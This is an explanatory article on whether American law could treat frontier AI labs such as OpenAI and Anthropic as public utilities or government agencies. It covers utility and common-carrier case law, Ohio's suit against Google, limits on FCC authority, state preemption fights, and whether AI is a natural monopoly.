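# Treating AI labs as public utilities or government agencies in the United States

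## What does it mean to treat an AI lab as a public utility or a government agency?

A public utility is a business, usually private, that the law requires to serve the public on regulated terms because others depend on its service. An investor-owned electric company, for example, must get a state commission to approve its prices and must serve any household that will pay them. A government agency is part of the government. Officials run it, and Congress decides what it may do and spend. Since 2023, American law professors, politicians, columnists and AI executives have suggested one status or the other, or a blend of both, for frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

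Much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish regulation, ownership and pressure. A commission can set a company's prices without owning shares in it, and a government that owns half a company can still let the managers decide what to charge. A government can also get much of what it wants without setting prices or owning shares, by using contracts, export rules and threats. This is what people usually mean by "soft nationalization".

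### What a frontier lab sells

Most of what a lab sells is metered. Software developers who build products on a lab's model connect to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. The lab charges them for each token (a fragment of text, often part of a word) that the model reads or writes. In September 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the standard price of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 model was $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

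Labs also sell monthly subscriptions to applications such as ChatGPT. To calculate its annualized revenue, Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and a month of subscription revenue by 12, then adds the two (Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison, 2026).

Agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps with little supervision, are pushing the business further toward metered pricing, because every step uses tokens. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects subscriptions to disappear. The same analyst put business customers at roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, with more than 1,000 of them spending at a rate of over $1 million a year. Anthropic's main customers are therefore more like factories paying an industrial electricity rate than households.

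The comparison with electricity is loose in one respect, because a kilowatt-hour is the same quantity whoever sells it, while the amount of text in a token depends on the lab's software. AllMind reports that the software in Claude 4.7 and later models cuts the same text into about 30% more tokens. This matters for any regulator because the price of the same piece of work can go up while the price per token stays flat.

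### The AI stack

A lab's model depends on other companies' products, and other companies' products depend on the model. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, gave what they believe is the first account of this supply chain in the legal literature. They divide the "AI stack" into four layers:

- **Hardware:** the chips that do the calculations, and the factories and machines that make them.
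- **Cloud computing:** the data centers, servers and networks that companies rent for training and running models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this layer.
- **Models:** the data, the models trained on it, and the means of reaching them.
- **Applications:** the products people actually use.

A question to ChatGPT passes through all four layers. When the article appeared, the application used OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made.

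Within the model layer, how customers get access to a model makes a large legal difference. Some developers post their models on a public hub, where anyone can download and alter a copy. Others keep the model on machines they own or rent and let customers use it only through an API, which is how the leading American labs sell their best models. A duty to serve customers has little effect when they already have a copy, but it matters for API customers because the lab can cut off their access.

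The choice of layer also determines which companies a utility law would cover. Narechania and Sitaraman saw a small oligopoly controlling the technologies that applications depend on. A later paper on supply-chain chokepoints, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), scored all the layers on one index of concentration, which reaches its maximum when a market has a single supplier. Lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips, scores the maximum. Chip packaging scores 8,100, memory 4,174 and cloud computing about 1,410. Models score about 1,150 by usage, about 500 by firm and more than 5,000 by country. These scores support Narechania and Sitaraman's worry about chips much more than their worry about models, so concentration alone would be a weak reason to start utility regulation with frontier labs.

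### Legal positions, from least to most public control

American law allows several arrangements between leaving a private business fully independent and making it part of the government. The table lists them in order of public control, each with an example from outside AI.

| Legal position | Who owns it | Who sets its terms | Who can sue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company (a software firm) | Private shareholders | Managers, by contract, within general laws such as antitrust and consumer protection | Customers, injured people, competitors, shareholders and public enforcers |
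| Licensed company (a drug maker) | Private shareholders | Managers set most prices; a regulator decides whether the firm may sell, and on what safety conditions | The same people; the regulator can also penalize a breach of the conditions |
| Regulated utility (an investor-owned electric company) | Usually private shareholders | A commission approves prices and service terms, and the firm must serve everyone who accepts them | Customers usually complain to the commission first; courts review its orders but rarely award damages over a price it approved |
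| Government corporation (the Tennessee Valley Authority) | The government | A board that the government appoints, within the statute that created the corporation | Whoever the statute allows; Congress let people sue the Tennessee Valley Authority in its own name |
| Contractor-run laboratory (Los Alamos National Laboratory) | The government owns the site and equipment; a contractor employs the staff | A government department, through the contract | People can sue the contractor, which can sometimes use the government's own defenses |
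| Agency (NASA) | No separate owner; it is part of the government | Congress and the president, through statutes, budgets and appointments | Only those whom Congress has allowed to sue, as it has for many negligence claims and for unlawful agency decisions |

The order is a simplification, because ownership and regulation can vary independently. A power company with a nuclear plant is both licensed and regulated as a utility. The Tennessee Valley Authority sells electricity as a utility does, but the government owns it. According to *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026), it was created because only about 10% of rural Americans had electricity in the 1930s, largely because private utilities would not run lines to places where they expected too little profit.

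Companies can also move both into and out of government control. President Wilson put the telephone and telegraph lines under the Post Office in July 1918, and the government gave them back about a year later. The telephone business then spent decades as a regulated private monopoly, until the government broke it up in 1984 and the industry moved closer to ordinary competition.

Regulating an AI lab as a utility and taking ownership of it require separate legal acts. Narechania and Sitaraman think that Congress could impose any of the utility rules they favor by statute, and that courts or existing agencies could probably impose some of them without a new statute. The Constitution lets the government take private property, including corporate stock, if it pays "just compensation". Porcaro (2026) points out in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that shareholders could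 still argue that a president who acted alone needed the approval of Congress.

### Three meanings of "utility"

When people say that AI is or will be a utility, they may mean how it is sold, how much people depend on it, or its legal status.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used the word "utility" to describe a way of selling AI. At an infrastructure conference held by the investment firm BlackRock in March 2026, he said that OpenAI foresees a future in which intelligence is "a utility, like electricity or water", and people buy it from the company on a meter. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports that he also wanted it to become "too cheap to meter", an old energy-industry slogan that he admitted never quite came true. He did not offer to let a commission set the price or to serve every customer who asked.

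Gizmodo read the remark as a tacit admission that AI will need public subsidy, a suspicion with some basis in OpenAI's earlier statements. Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, had spoken of a federal "backstop" for financing data centers, and Altman had called the government the likely "insurer of last resort", before the company's executives retreated from the idea. But a guarantee of that kind would protect lenders and shareholders without giving customers any rights, so it is a poor guide to what utility status means.

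Other speakers use the word "utility" to say how much people will come to depend on AI. Gulf News' *AI will be more important than electricity* reports that Peng Xiao, who runs the Emirati technology group G42, predicted that AI would become a more important utility than electricity. The AI ethics scholar Joanna Bryson uses the word in a similar sense. In *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, she answers yes because of the companies' size, power and international reach, and wants governments to regulate them by treaty. She would apply the same ideas to pharmaceuticals, finance and consultancies, so her use of the word is much broader than the American legal category. A legislature might cite dependence as a reason to regulate a business, but dependence creates no duty until someone with legal authority acts on it.

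Public utility law has a long history and covers more than pipes and wires. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) lists railroads, airlines, pipelines, telephones, broadcasting, banks, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses among the businesses that American law has governed on utility principles. Lawmakers and judges decided which businesses to include by analogy rather than by a checklist. A utility must usually serve every customer who accepts its published terms. It must also follow a rule of nondiscrimination, which means giving similarly situated customers the same price, speed and quality, and a tariff, which is the schedule of prices and terms it files with its regulator. A common carrier, such as a railroad or telephone company, has a similar duty not to discriminate unreasonably, because it publicly offers to carry goods or messages for anyone.

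Suppose a lab cuts off a startup whose product competes with one of the lab's own applications. If calling the lab a "utility" means only that it charges by usage, the startup has whatever rights its contract gives it, which may be none. If it means that customers depend on the lab, the cutoff may hurt the startup badly, but that dependence doesn't by itself give the startup more rights. The startup can ask a regulator to order the lab to restore service only if the lab is legally a utility.

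### How the idea spread

The proposal to give AI companies that status came from law schools. In October 2023 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research center at Vanderbilt Law School that Ganesh Sitaraman directs, released the antimonopoly paper along with a policy brief and a poll. According to the center's list of publications, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman presented the four-layer stack to a United States Senate forum on AI that November. Later papers on the list made narrower proposals, including utility-style rules for cloud companies in September 2025 and a neutrality rule for the labs in January 2026. The neutrality rule was modeled on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

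By July 2025 the socialist magazine Jacobin had taken up the idea in *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, which likened AI models to electric infrastructure and paired regulation with a public jobs program for displaced workers. In June 2026 the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan wrote a commentary that also ran in The Sun Daily, a Malaysian newspaper, as *Will AI become a public utility?* Despite its title, the column is mostly about governments buying shares. It moves from "quasi-utilities" to state ownership as though one led naturally to the other.

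The debate in Congress shifted in the same way. Sitaraman had brought senators a case about market structure, but in June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. A public fund would hold the shares, and Gioino reports that its votes and board seats would let the government block decisions it judged harmful. President Trump said there was "something very interesting" about public stakes. Altman suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake...* (Moon, 2026). As reported, none of these plans would require a lab to serve anyone or publish its rates.

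Some advocates want both kinds of control. Harvard's Ash Center uses the term "Public AI" for a program that combines publicly owned computing, data and models with utility-style regulation of private companies. The publicly owned part would normally be a new government service operating alongside private labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which could stay in private hands. Opponents tend to reject the whole range of proposals. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for central management or state ownership.

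### Where the labs stand in December 2026

No frontier lab is legally a regulated public utility, a government corporation, a contractor-run government laboratory or a government agency.

Anthropic's status is the easiest to misread because the company is "public" in two senses. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of private company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated social purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This status gives customers no right to service. Anthropic also went public in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion by selling shares on the Nasdaq exchange, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, but its public shareholders do not control it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which an independent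 trust elects a majority of the board, and a company belonging to the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. At OpenAI, Porcaro notes, a nonprofit with 26% of the stock appoints the entire board. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a listed company.

The government stakes that politicians discussed over the summer had not turned into public ownership either. In early July, days after the news of OpenAI's offer, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that no such talks had taken place with Anthropic. On October 30 the journalist Spencer Ackerman was still demanding a takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), and in November Porcaro was still treating a seizure as hypothetical.

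The federal government had exerted power over the labs by other means. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its models, while the Department of War was moving its AI work to other suppliers. Neither the export control nor the department's change of suppliers affected who owned Anthropic or required it to serve anyone. Congress was doing little. As of late September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterm elections was a weak one about household electricity bills.

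## How does American law decide that a business is a public utility?

A business usually becomes a public utility when a legislature passes a statute naming its industry. Courts decide whether such statutes are constitutional, and since 1934 they have almost always upheld them. Courts can also declare a business a common carrier without a statute, under old judge-made rules. Ohio tried to have Google's search engine declared a common carrier under those rules, but lost in 2025 and again on appeal in 2026.

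### Grain, meat and milk

In 1871 Illinois capped the price of storing grain in Chicago's warehouses. Much of the Midwest's grain passed through them, and the nine firms that controlled them agreed on prices every year. Ira Munn, who ran one of the warehouses, argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment by depriving him of property without due process. The Supreme Court rejected his argument by seven votes to two in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), according to a case summary from Oxford University Press.

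Chief Justice Morrison Waite borrowed his test in *Munn* from Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge who had written about ports. Hale thought that once an owner invited the public to use a wharf and its crane, the charges had to be "reasonable and moderate", according to the encyclopedia entry *Affected With a Public Interest*. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted Hale's phrase, holding that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. Waite reasoned that people who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of that use, including the price charged. If a legislature abused this power, he wrote, the remedy was to vote it out.

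Justice Stephen Field objected in dissent that the public has an interest in nearly every business, so a legislature could now set the price of anything. Justice Joseph Bradley, who had voted with Waite, soon read the decision more narrowly, making the test whether the business had become a practical monopoly. The Court later departed from that reading. In 1892 it reaffirmed *Munn* and upheld a New York law that capped the charge for handling grain at five-eighths of a cent a bushel. Two years later it upheld a similar law in North Dakota, where hundreds of grain elevators competed.

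The Court changed direction in *Wolff Packing Co. v. Court of Industrial Relations* (1923). Kansas had declared by statute that the food, clothing and fuel industries were affected with a public interest, and had set up a tribunal with power to fix wages in them. The tribunal ordered a small meatpacker to raise its pay. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for a unanimous Court, held that a legislature could not give a business this status merely by declaring it, because judges had to check. He recognized three groups of businesses that qualified:

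- those that operate under a public grant of privileges, such as railroads and other utilities;
- a few occupations that the law had treated as exceptional for centuries, such as inns and gristmills;
- businesses that had become public over time, usually because people could not do without the service and would face exorbitant charges if nobody regulated it.

Neither the meatpacker nor an ordinary butcher or baker belonged to any of these groups. Over the next six years the Court used the same reasoning to strike down state controls on theater ticket resale, employment agency fees and gasoline prices.

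This approach lasted until *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). Milk prices had collapsed in the Depression, and a New York board had set a minimum retail price of nine cents a quart. Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, was convicted of selling two quarts of milk and a five-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents, the minimum price for the milk alone. Writing for a 5–4 majority, Justice Owen Roberts conceded that the milk business was not a public utility and had no monopoly or franchise, but he upheld the law. He wrote that there was no closed category of businesses affected with a public interest, and that the phrase meant only that an industry was subject to control for the public good, given an adequate reason. A price law satisfies due process if it is not arbitrary and has a real relation to a legitimate aim.

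Under *Wolff Packing*, an AI lab could have demanded that a judge decide whether its business was public enough to regulate, but *Nebbia* left that choice almost entirely to legislators. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) reach a similar view of a related policy, licensing AI models. They consider the due process risk negligible if the regulator is clear about what a lab is entitled to and when. The economic case for utility status therefore matters mainly for persuading legislators.

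A 1925 Supreme Court decision may still limit a state's power to make a business serve the public. Michigan had passed a statute that turned a trucker who hauled car bodies under private contracts into a common carrier. The Court held that forcing him to serve the public would take his property for public use without compensation. *Nebbia* concerned a grocer's prices and left open whether a state can make a business accept customers it never offered to serve. An AI lab that sold only through negotiated contracts could raise the trucker's objection, but the objection would be much weaker from a lab that already opens accounts for anyone with a payment card.

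### Becoming a common carrier without a statute

Judges imposed duties to serve long before legislatures did. The Ohio Court of Appeals traced this history in its Google opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026). Medieval English courts required people in certain "public callings" to accept all customers. The first reported case, in 1348, was about a ferryman, and by the seventeenth century the duty also covered innkeepers and farriers.

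Ohio's modern test has two parts. A business must carry people or property from place to place for hire, as a regular business. It must also hold itself out to the public as willing to serve everyone without distinction.

A business holds itself out to the public through what it advertises and how it treats the people who seek its service. A federal appeals court explained this in a 1976 dispute over mobile radio services. It said a company can be a common carrier even if only a fraction of the public has any use for its service, but not if its practice is to decide customer by customer whether to deal and on what terms.

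### Ohio's suit against Google

Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, sued Google in June 2021, asking a county court to declare Google Search a common carrier or a public utility. In his office's announcement, *AG Yost Files Landmark Lawsuit to Declare Google a Public Utility* (2021), he accused the company of using its dominance in search to steer people to its own products, and said that the owner of a railroad or an electric company has to treat everyone the same. His *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2021) stressed that anyone can use the search engine without signing a contract or paying a fee.

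Jones Day (2025), the law firm that defended Google, reports that it got the public utility claim dismissed before the parties exchanged evidence. Such claims are hard to win under Ohio precedent because courts consider, among other things, whether the public has a legal right to demand the service. A business will struggle to meet that condition if no law yet obliges it to serve the public.

The common-carrier claim lasted longer. In May 2022 Judge James Schuck refused to dismiss it, which Yost's office celebrated in *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (2022). The ruling only let Ohio try to prove its case. After documents, depositions and expert testimony, Schuck ruled for Google on August 15, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats Ohio AG's Suit to Regulate Search as Public Utility* (2025) reports that he did so on the grounds that Google Search does not transport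 property and does not offer its results indifferently, so he did not need to consider Google's arguments about free speech and federal law.

Yost appealed two weeks later, and on June 8, 2026 three appeals judges upheld the decision. On the carrying part of the test, Judge Andrew King wrote that traditional carriers "do not create the cargo they transport". He contrasted a phone company, which delivers the caller's words unaltered, with Google, which takes a short query, ranks and filters what it finds in its own index, and sends back a page that did not exist before.

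King's reasoning on whether Google holds itself out as serving everyone is less convincing. Google lets practically anyone search, and King was willing to assume that its terms of service would not justify refusing queries. He relied instead on the fact that Google charges searchers nothing. Common-carrier law mostly regulates rates, so a court would have no rate to review and would end up supervising the ranking of results. That is a good reason to doubt that a court could design a remedy, but it has little to do with whether Google serves everyone.

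Yost also argued that Google had become so dominant that its business was affected with a public interest, as in *Munn*. King answered that *Munn* gives legislatures a constitutional basis for regulating but does not allow judges to skip the two-part test when no legislature has acted. He added that a ruling for Ohio might conflict with federal communications law and the First Amendment.

The June 2026 decision is the latest known ruling in the case. Yost had left office by then, and the law professor Eric Goldman guessed that Yost's successor would not think the suit worth continuing. Goldman, who had mocked the claim from the start, joked on his blog, in *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)*, that AI outputs might be called common carriage in a second round of litigation.

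### Would a lab that screens its users pass the test?

On King's reasoning, a lab would fail the carrying part of the test more clearly than Google did. A search page at least contains links to other people's work, while a language model writes a new answer that neither the customer nor any third party sent. The old test fits cloud services better than AI models, because a company that rents out servers on which customers run their own models and data is doing something closer to carriage.

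The objection about price would not help a lab that sells by the token, because it publishes rates, customers pay them, and a court could compare what two similar customers paid. If a judge relaxed the carrying requirement, the argument would turn to whether the lab holds itself out as serving the public, and how the lab screens would matter a great deal.

Frontier labs commonly publish usage policies that forbid activities such as building weapons, and close the accounts of people who break them. A business can have rules like these and still be a common carrier. Railroads could refuse dangerous goods, and innkeepers could turn away violent guests, without losing their status, because the same conditions applied to everyone. A lab that opens an account for anyone who accepts its policy and pays the listed price is arguably holding itself out to the public.

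The answer changes if the lab reserves a model for organizations it has picked or negotiates each contract separately, because the 1976 court treated such individual decisions as a sign of private business. The same company could be a private business in this sense when it offers its most dangerous model through a closed program, but not when it offers its ordinary models through a public API.

This makes the common-law test a poor tool for anyone who wants labs to serve more people, since a lab could avoid the duty by screening customers more strictly and keeping more discretion over whom it accepts. A legislature can impose the duty by statute whatever the company's current practice, though there is constitutional doubt about whether it can do so for businesses that never dealt with the public.

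### The statutory route

Most American utilities got their status from legislation. Congress brought railroads under federal regulation with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, extended it to telegraph and telephone companies in 1910, and rewrote the rules for those companies in the Communications Act of 1934. State utility codes typically list the businesses they cover, such as companies that supply electricity, gas or water, and put a commission in charge of them. King noted that Ohio's legislature had never added search engines to its list.

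A statute for AI would have to define the covered service, choose a regulator and specify the duties. Sitaraman emphasizes that utility regulation never followed a single model, so legislators could, for instance, require nondiscrimination without setting prices.

The hard part is defining which AI businesses a utility law would cover. Under the Communications Act, a company is a common carrier only to the extent that it provides a telecommunications service, so its other businesses are not treated as common carriage. A law written the same way could cover Google's sale of access to its models but not its search engine. Bills in Congress have tended to sort AI companies by size instead. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill whose requirements for audits and incident reports grow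 with the size of the developer. Size suits a safety law because the largest developers build the most capable models, but it would be a crude test for a utility law. A big lab may have many competitors, and a small one may be the only supplier of something its customers need.

### Why an agency probably cannot use an old statute

Passing a statute is slow, so a president who wanted to regulate labs as utilities might look for an agency that already has the power. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would be an obvious candidate because it regulates common carriers, but its experience with net neutrality suggests that the attempt would fail.

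The Communications Act lets the FCC regulate a "telecommunications service" as common carriage, but not an "information service." A telecommunications service transmits information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. An information service offers a capability for generating, storing, transforming or retrieving information, among other things. Broadband internet access has features of both. The FCC classified it as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that decision under President Trump, and reclassified it as a telecommunications service in 2024 to restore net neutrality.

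For most of that period, courts allowed these reversals because of *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. They may consider the agency's view but do not have to follow it. Congress can still write a statute that gives an agency discretion.

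The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Loper Bright* to the FCC on January 2, 2025. It concluded that broadband providers offer an information service because they give customers the capability to retrieve and use information online. The FCC therefore had no authority to impose its net neutrality rules, and the court set them aside.

An AI model would be a harder case for the FCC than broadband was. A broadband company at least moves packets of data without rewriting them. A model is built to produce text that the user did not supply, and "generating" information is the first activity listed in the statutory definition of an information service.

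Even an agency with a more promising statute would face the major questions doctrine. The doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), requires an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress. Vague or rarely used language is not enough. A different Sixth Circuit panel had relied on the doctrine in August 2024, when it put the net neutrality rules on hold. Deciding who may buy frontier AI, and at what price, would almost certainly count as a major question. Mark and Scher reach that conclusion about licensing, and they think Congress would have to pass a new law to authorize it.

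Narechania and Sitaraman were more hopeful about what existing agencies could do when they wrote in October 2023, while *Chevron* was still good law. Their view is much harder to defend after *Loper Bright* and the net neutrality ruling, at least for duties as heavy as serving all customers or charging approved rates.

### What a state could do alone

States regulated utilities before the federal government did, and *Munn* and *Nebbia* both upheld state laws. A state legislature could add AI models to its utility code and tell its commission to supervise sales to customers in the state. A state law would face the same free-speech objections as a federal one, along with two problems that a federal law would not.

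The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts read that grant as an implied limit on the states. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that Rhode Island could not regulate the price of electricity that a local company sold to a distributor in Massachusetts. Congress filled the gap in 1935 by giving a federal commission control of wholesale electricity sales across state lines. The Court has since replaced its strict 1927 rule with a test that weighs a law's local benefits against its burden on interstate trade. A state rule about local sales might well survive this test. But a lab in California may answer a customer in Ohio from servers in Texas, and it would argue that a price set for Ohio disrupts a single national service.

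The other problem is preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. King suggested that federal communications law might preempt carrier duties for search engines, because Congress left information services outside common carriage. Federal appeals courts have been more favorable to states in broadband disputes. In 2024 the Second Circuit, in New York, upheld a state law that makes internet providers offer plans to low-income households for about $15 a month. The court reasoned that the FCC cannot stop a state from setting rates for an information service if the FCC has no power to set them itself. The Supreme Court declined to review the case. The same reasoning would help a state that wanted to regulate AI prices.

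Congress could settle the matter with a law that expressly bars such state rules. The Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state AI regulation in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). President Trump called for a single federal standard that November, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), and signed an executive order against state AI laws in December. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, but this one directed the Justice Department to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.

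The Justice Department's lawsuits have not yet settled much about preemption. In April 2026 it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, attacking the law for imposing what an official called "woke DEI ideology", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the department did not mention the law's effects on interstate commerce in its complaint.

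Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the department backed xAI again in August, this time against a Minnesota ban on software that generates fake nude images of people. xAI bases this challenge on free speech. A federal judge refused to block the ban on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

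Legislation has moved slowly too. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability, and to do so without creating a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). In June a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Senators were working on a separate draft that would have overridden state AI laws and given the federal government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

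By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By the end of the month, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Congress had still not passed a general ban on state AI laws.

Whether states could regulate labs as utilities would depend on the wording of any future ban. A state law that required labs to serve all customers at published rates would govern the sale of finished models. Such a law probably does not "target[] the development" of models, so it might be allowed under a ban worded like the June draft. A ban on all state regulation of AI companies would rule it out, and only Congress could then make a lab a public utility.

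## Do frontier AI labs have the features that justified utility regulation elsewhere?

Frontier labs share some features with older utilities. They spend heavily to train a model before it earns any revenue, and many other businesses build on the result. But several labs compete at the frontier, the market leader has changed since 2023, and cheaper models follow within months. The evidence gives more reason to worry about an oligopoly and customer lock-in than about a monopoly.

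### When one firm is cheaper than two

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can produce the whole output for less than several firms would spend by dividing it among them. Let C(Q) be the lowest cost of producing a quantity Q. With two firms, the condition is

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for every way of splitting Q into two positive amounts, Q₁ and Q₂. The same must hold for splits among three or more firms. Economists call this property subadditivity. It concerns costs only, so a market can meet the definition while several firms are competing in it.

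Suppose that training a frontier model costs $5 billion, and that answering all customers' queries for a year costs $20 billion no matter how firms divide the work. One firm serving everyone would spend $25 billion. Two firms that each trained a model would spend $30 billion in total, with the extra $5 billion paying for a second model that does the same job as the first.

On these assumptions, any training cost above zero makes AI a natural monopoly. McNish (2026), in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, points out that almost all software meets this condition, because writing a program is expensive and supplying one more copy is nearly free. Yet video game companies compete well. The important question is how much money the second firm wastes, which depends heavily on the assumptions. The table varies those assumptions, using invented figures in billions of dollars.

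| Assumption | One firm | Two firms | Effect of the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion to train, $20 billion to run | 25 | 30 | Costs rise by 20% |
| The market grows, and running costs reach $200 billion | 205 | 210 | Costs rise by 2.4% |
| The second firm trains an equal model later, for a quarter of the price | 25 | 26.25 | Costs rise by 5% |
| One firm alone runs short of cheap computing capacity and pays $28 billion to serve everyone | 33 | 30 | Costs fall by 9% |

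Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, rely on all three of these variations. On market size, they compare a speculative $1 billion cost of training GPT-5 with OpenAI's running costs of perhaps $5 billion a year and its expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. This comparison favors their argument too much because it omits other fixed costs, such as researchers' salaries and failed experiments. The formal condition also still holds, because a larger market makes the duplicated spending less important but doesn't remove it.

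Goldstein and Salib's point about late followers is stronger. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training costs halve about every eight months. At that rate, a rival willing to wait 16 months could match an older model for a quarter of its original cost. They compare this to nineteenth-century railroads. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast, the first company's head start would soon have been worth little.

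The capacity argument holds only if the second firm has access to capacity that the first lacks, as Google may because it designs its own chips. If chips are scarce for everyone, two labs bidding for them will pay the same high price that one lab would have paid, so adding a second firm doesn't lower total costs.

The formula also assumes the two models are interchangeable. If one is better at programming and the other is quicker or cheaper for simple jobs, the second $5 billion has bought something customers want. Usage data suggest that customers want different things. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter, found that a model's price is only weakly related to how much people use it, with some expensive models proving popular and some very cheap ones attracting little use.

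AI models become obsolete quickly, and a monopolist would also have to keep replacing them, so the saving from having only one firm would recur with every generation. But a lab that stops investing can't rely on revenue from an old model for long. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked model versions on OpenRouter, where a software developer can change models by editing one line of code. A typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period. Newer versions from rival companies took about four-fifths of what it lost.

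Zhang and colleagues also ask whether this race wastes money, as the natural monopoly argument implies. In their model, labs invest too little, because a lab that improves its product gives users more value than it can charge for. That result depends on a simplified account of demand and pricing and holds rivals' plans fixed, but it is a reason not to assume that every additional training run is wasteful duplication, like a second railroad on the same route.

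### The case for regulating early

The natural monopoly argument was more persuasive in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead. In 2022, Narechania had argued that a system's average computing cost per query would keep falling as it answered more queries. He also pointed to a network effect, in which users supply data that improve the system, and the improvement attracts more users.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, reached a similar conclusion about the most capable models. They added that data, computing power and skilled staff were scarce, and that one company could make several related models more cheaply than several companies could. If the market for the most capable models became a monopoly or oligopoly, they thought regulators might have to treat the producers much like public utilities, with reasonable prices, quality standards and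 equal access. They saw less need for intervention in the market for less capable models, where they expected intense competition.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Narechania and Sitaraman, argues that a few companies controlling an essential input can do much of the harm that a monopolist can. They can overcharge, give their own products better terms, or copy the products of businesses that depend on them. Antitrust suits deal with these abuses one at a time and often take years, so Narechania and Sitaraman want rules in place before the companies become too entrenched, commercially and politically, for Congress to act.

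They also argue that AI does not change too quickly to regulate. Models change every few months, but the supply chain of chips, clouds, models and applications has stayed much the same. They doubt that freely available models would solve the problem, because those models still run on chips and clouds that a few companies control.

Goldstein and Salib object that this literature predates two important developments. One was the arrival of cheap, capable open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained numbers (the "weights") so that others can run them. The other was a shift toward reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in specially built environments and training strengthens whatever worked. Labs that improve their models this way depend less on user data, which weakens the network effect but may not have eliminated it. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial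 Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists customers' conversations and corrections among the advantages of established labs, but considers it an open question how durable that advantage is.

### Testing labs against Sitaraman's list

According to Sitaraman, utilities are usually inputs to other activities and usually services rather than goods, and something tends to limit competition among them.

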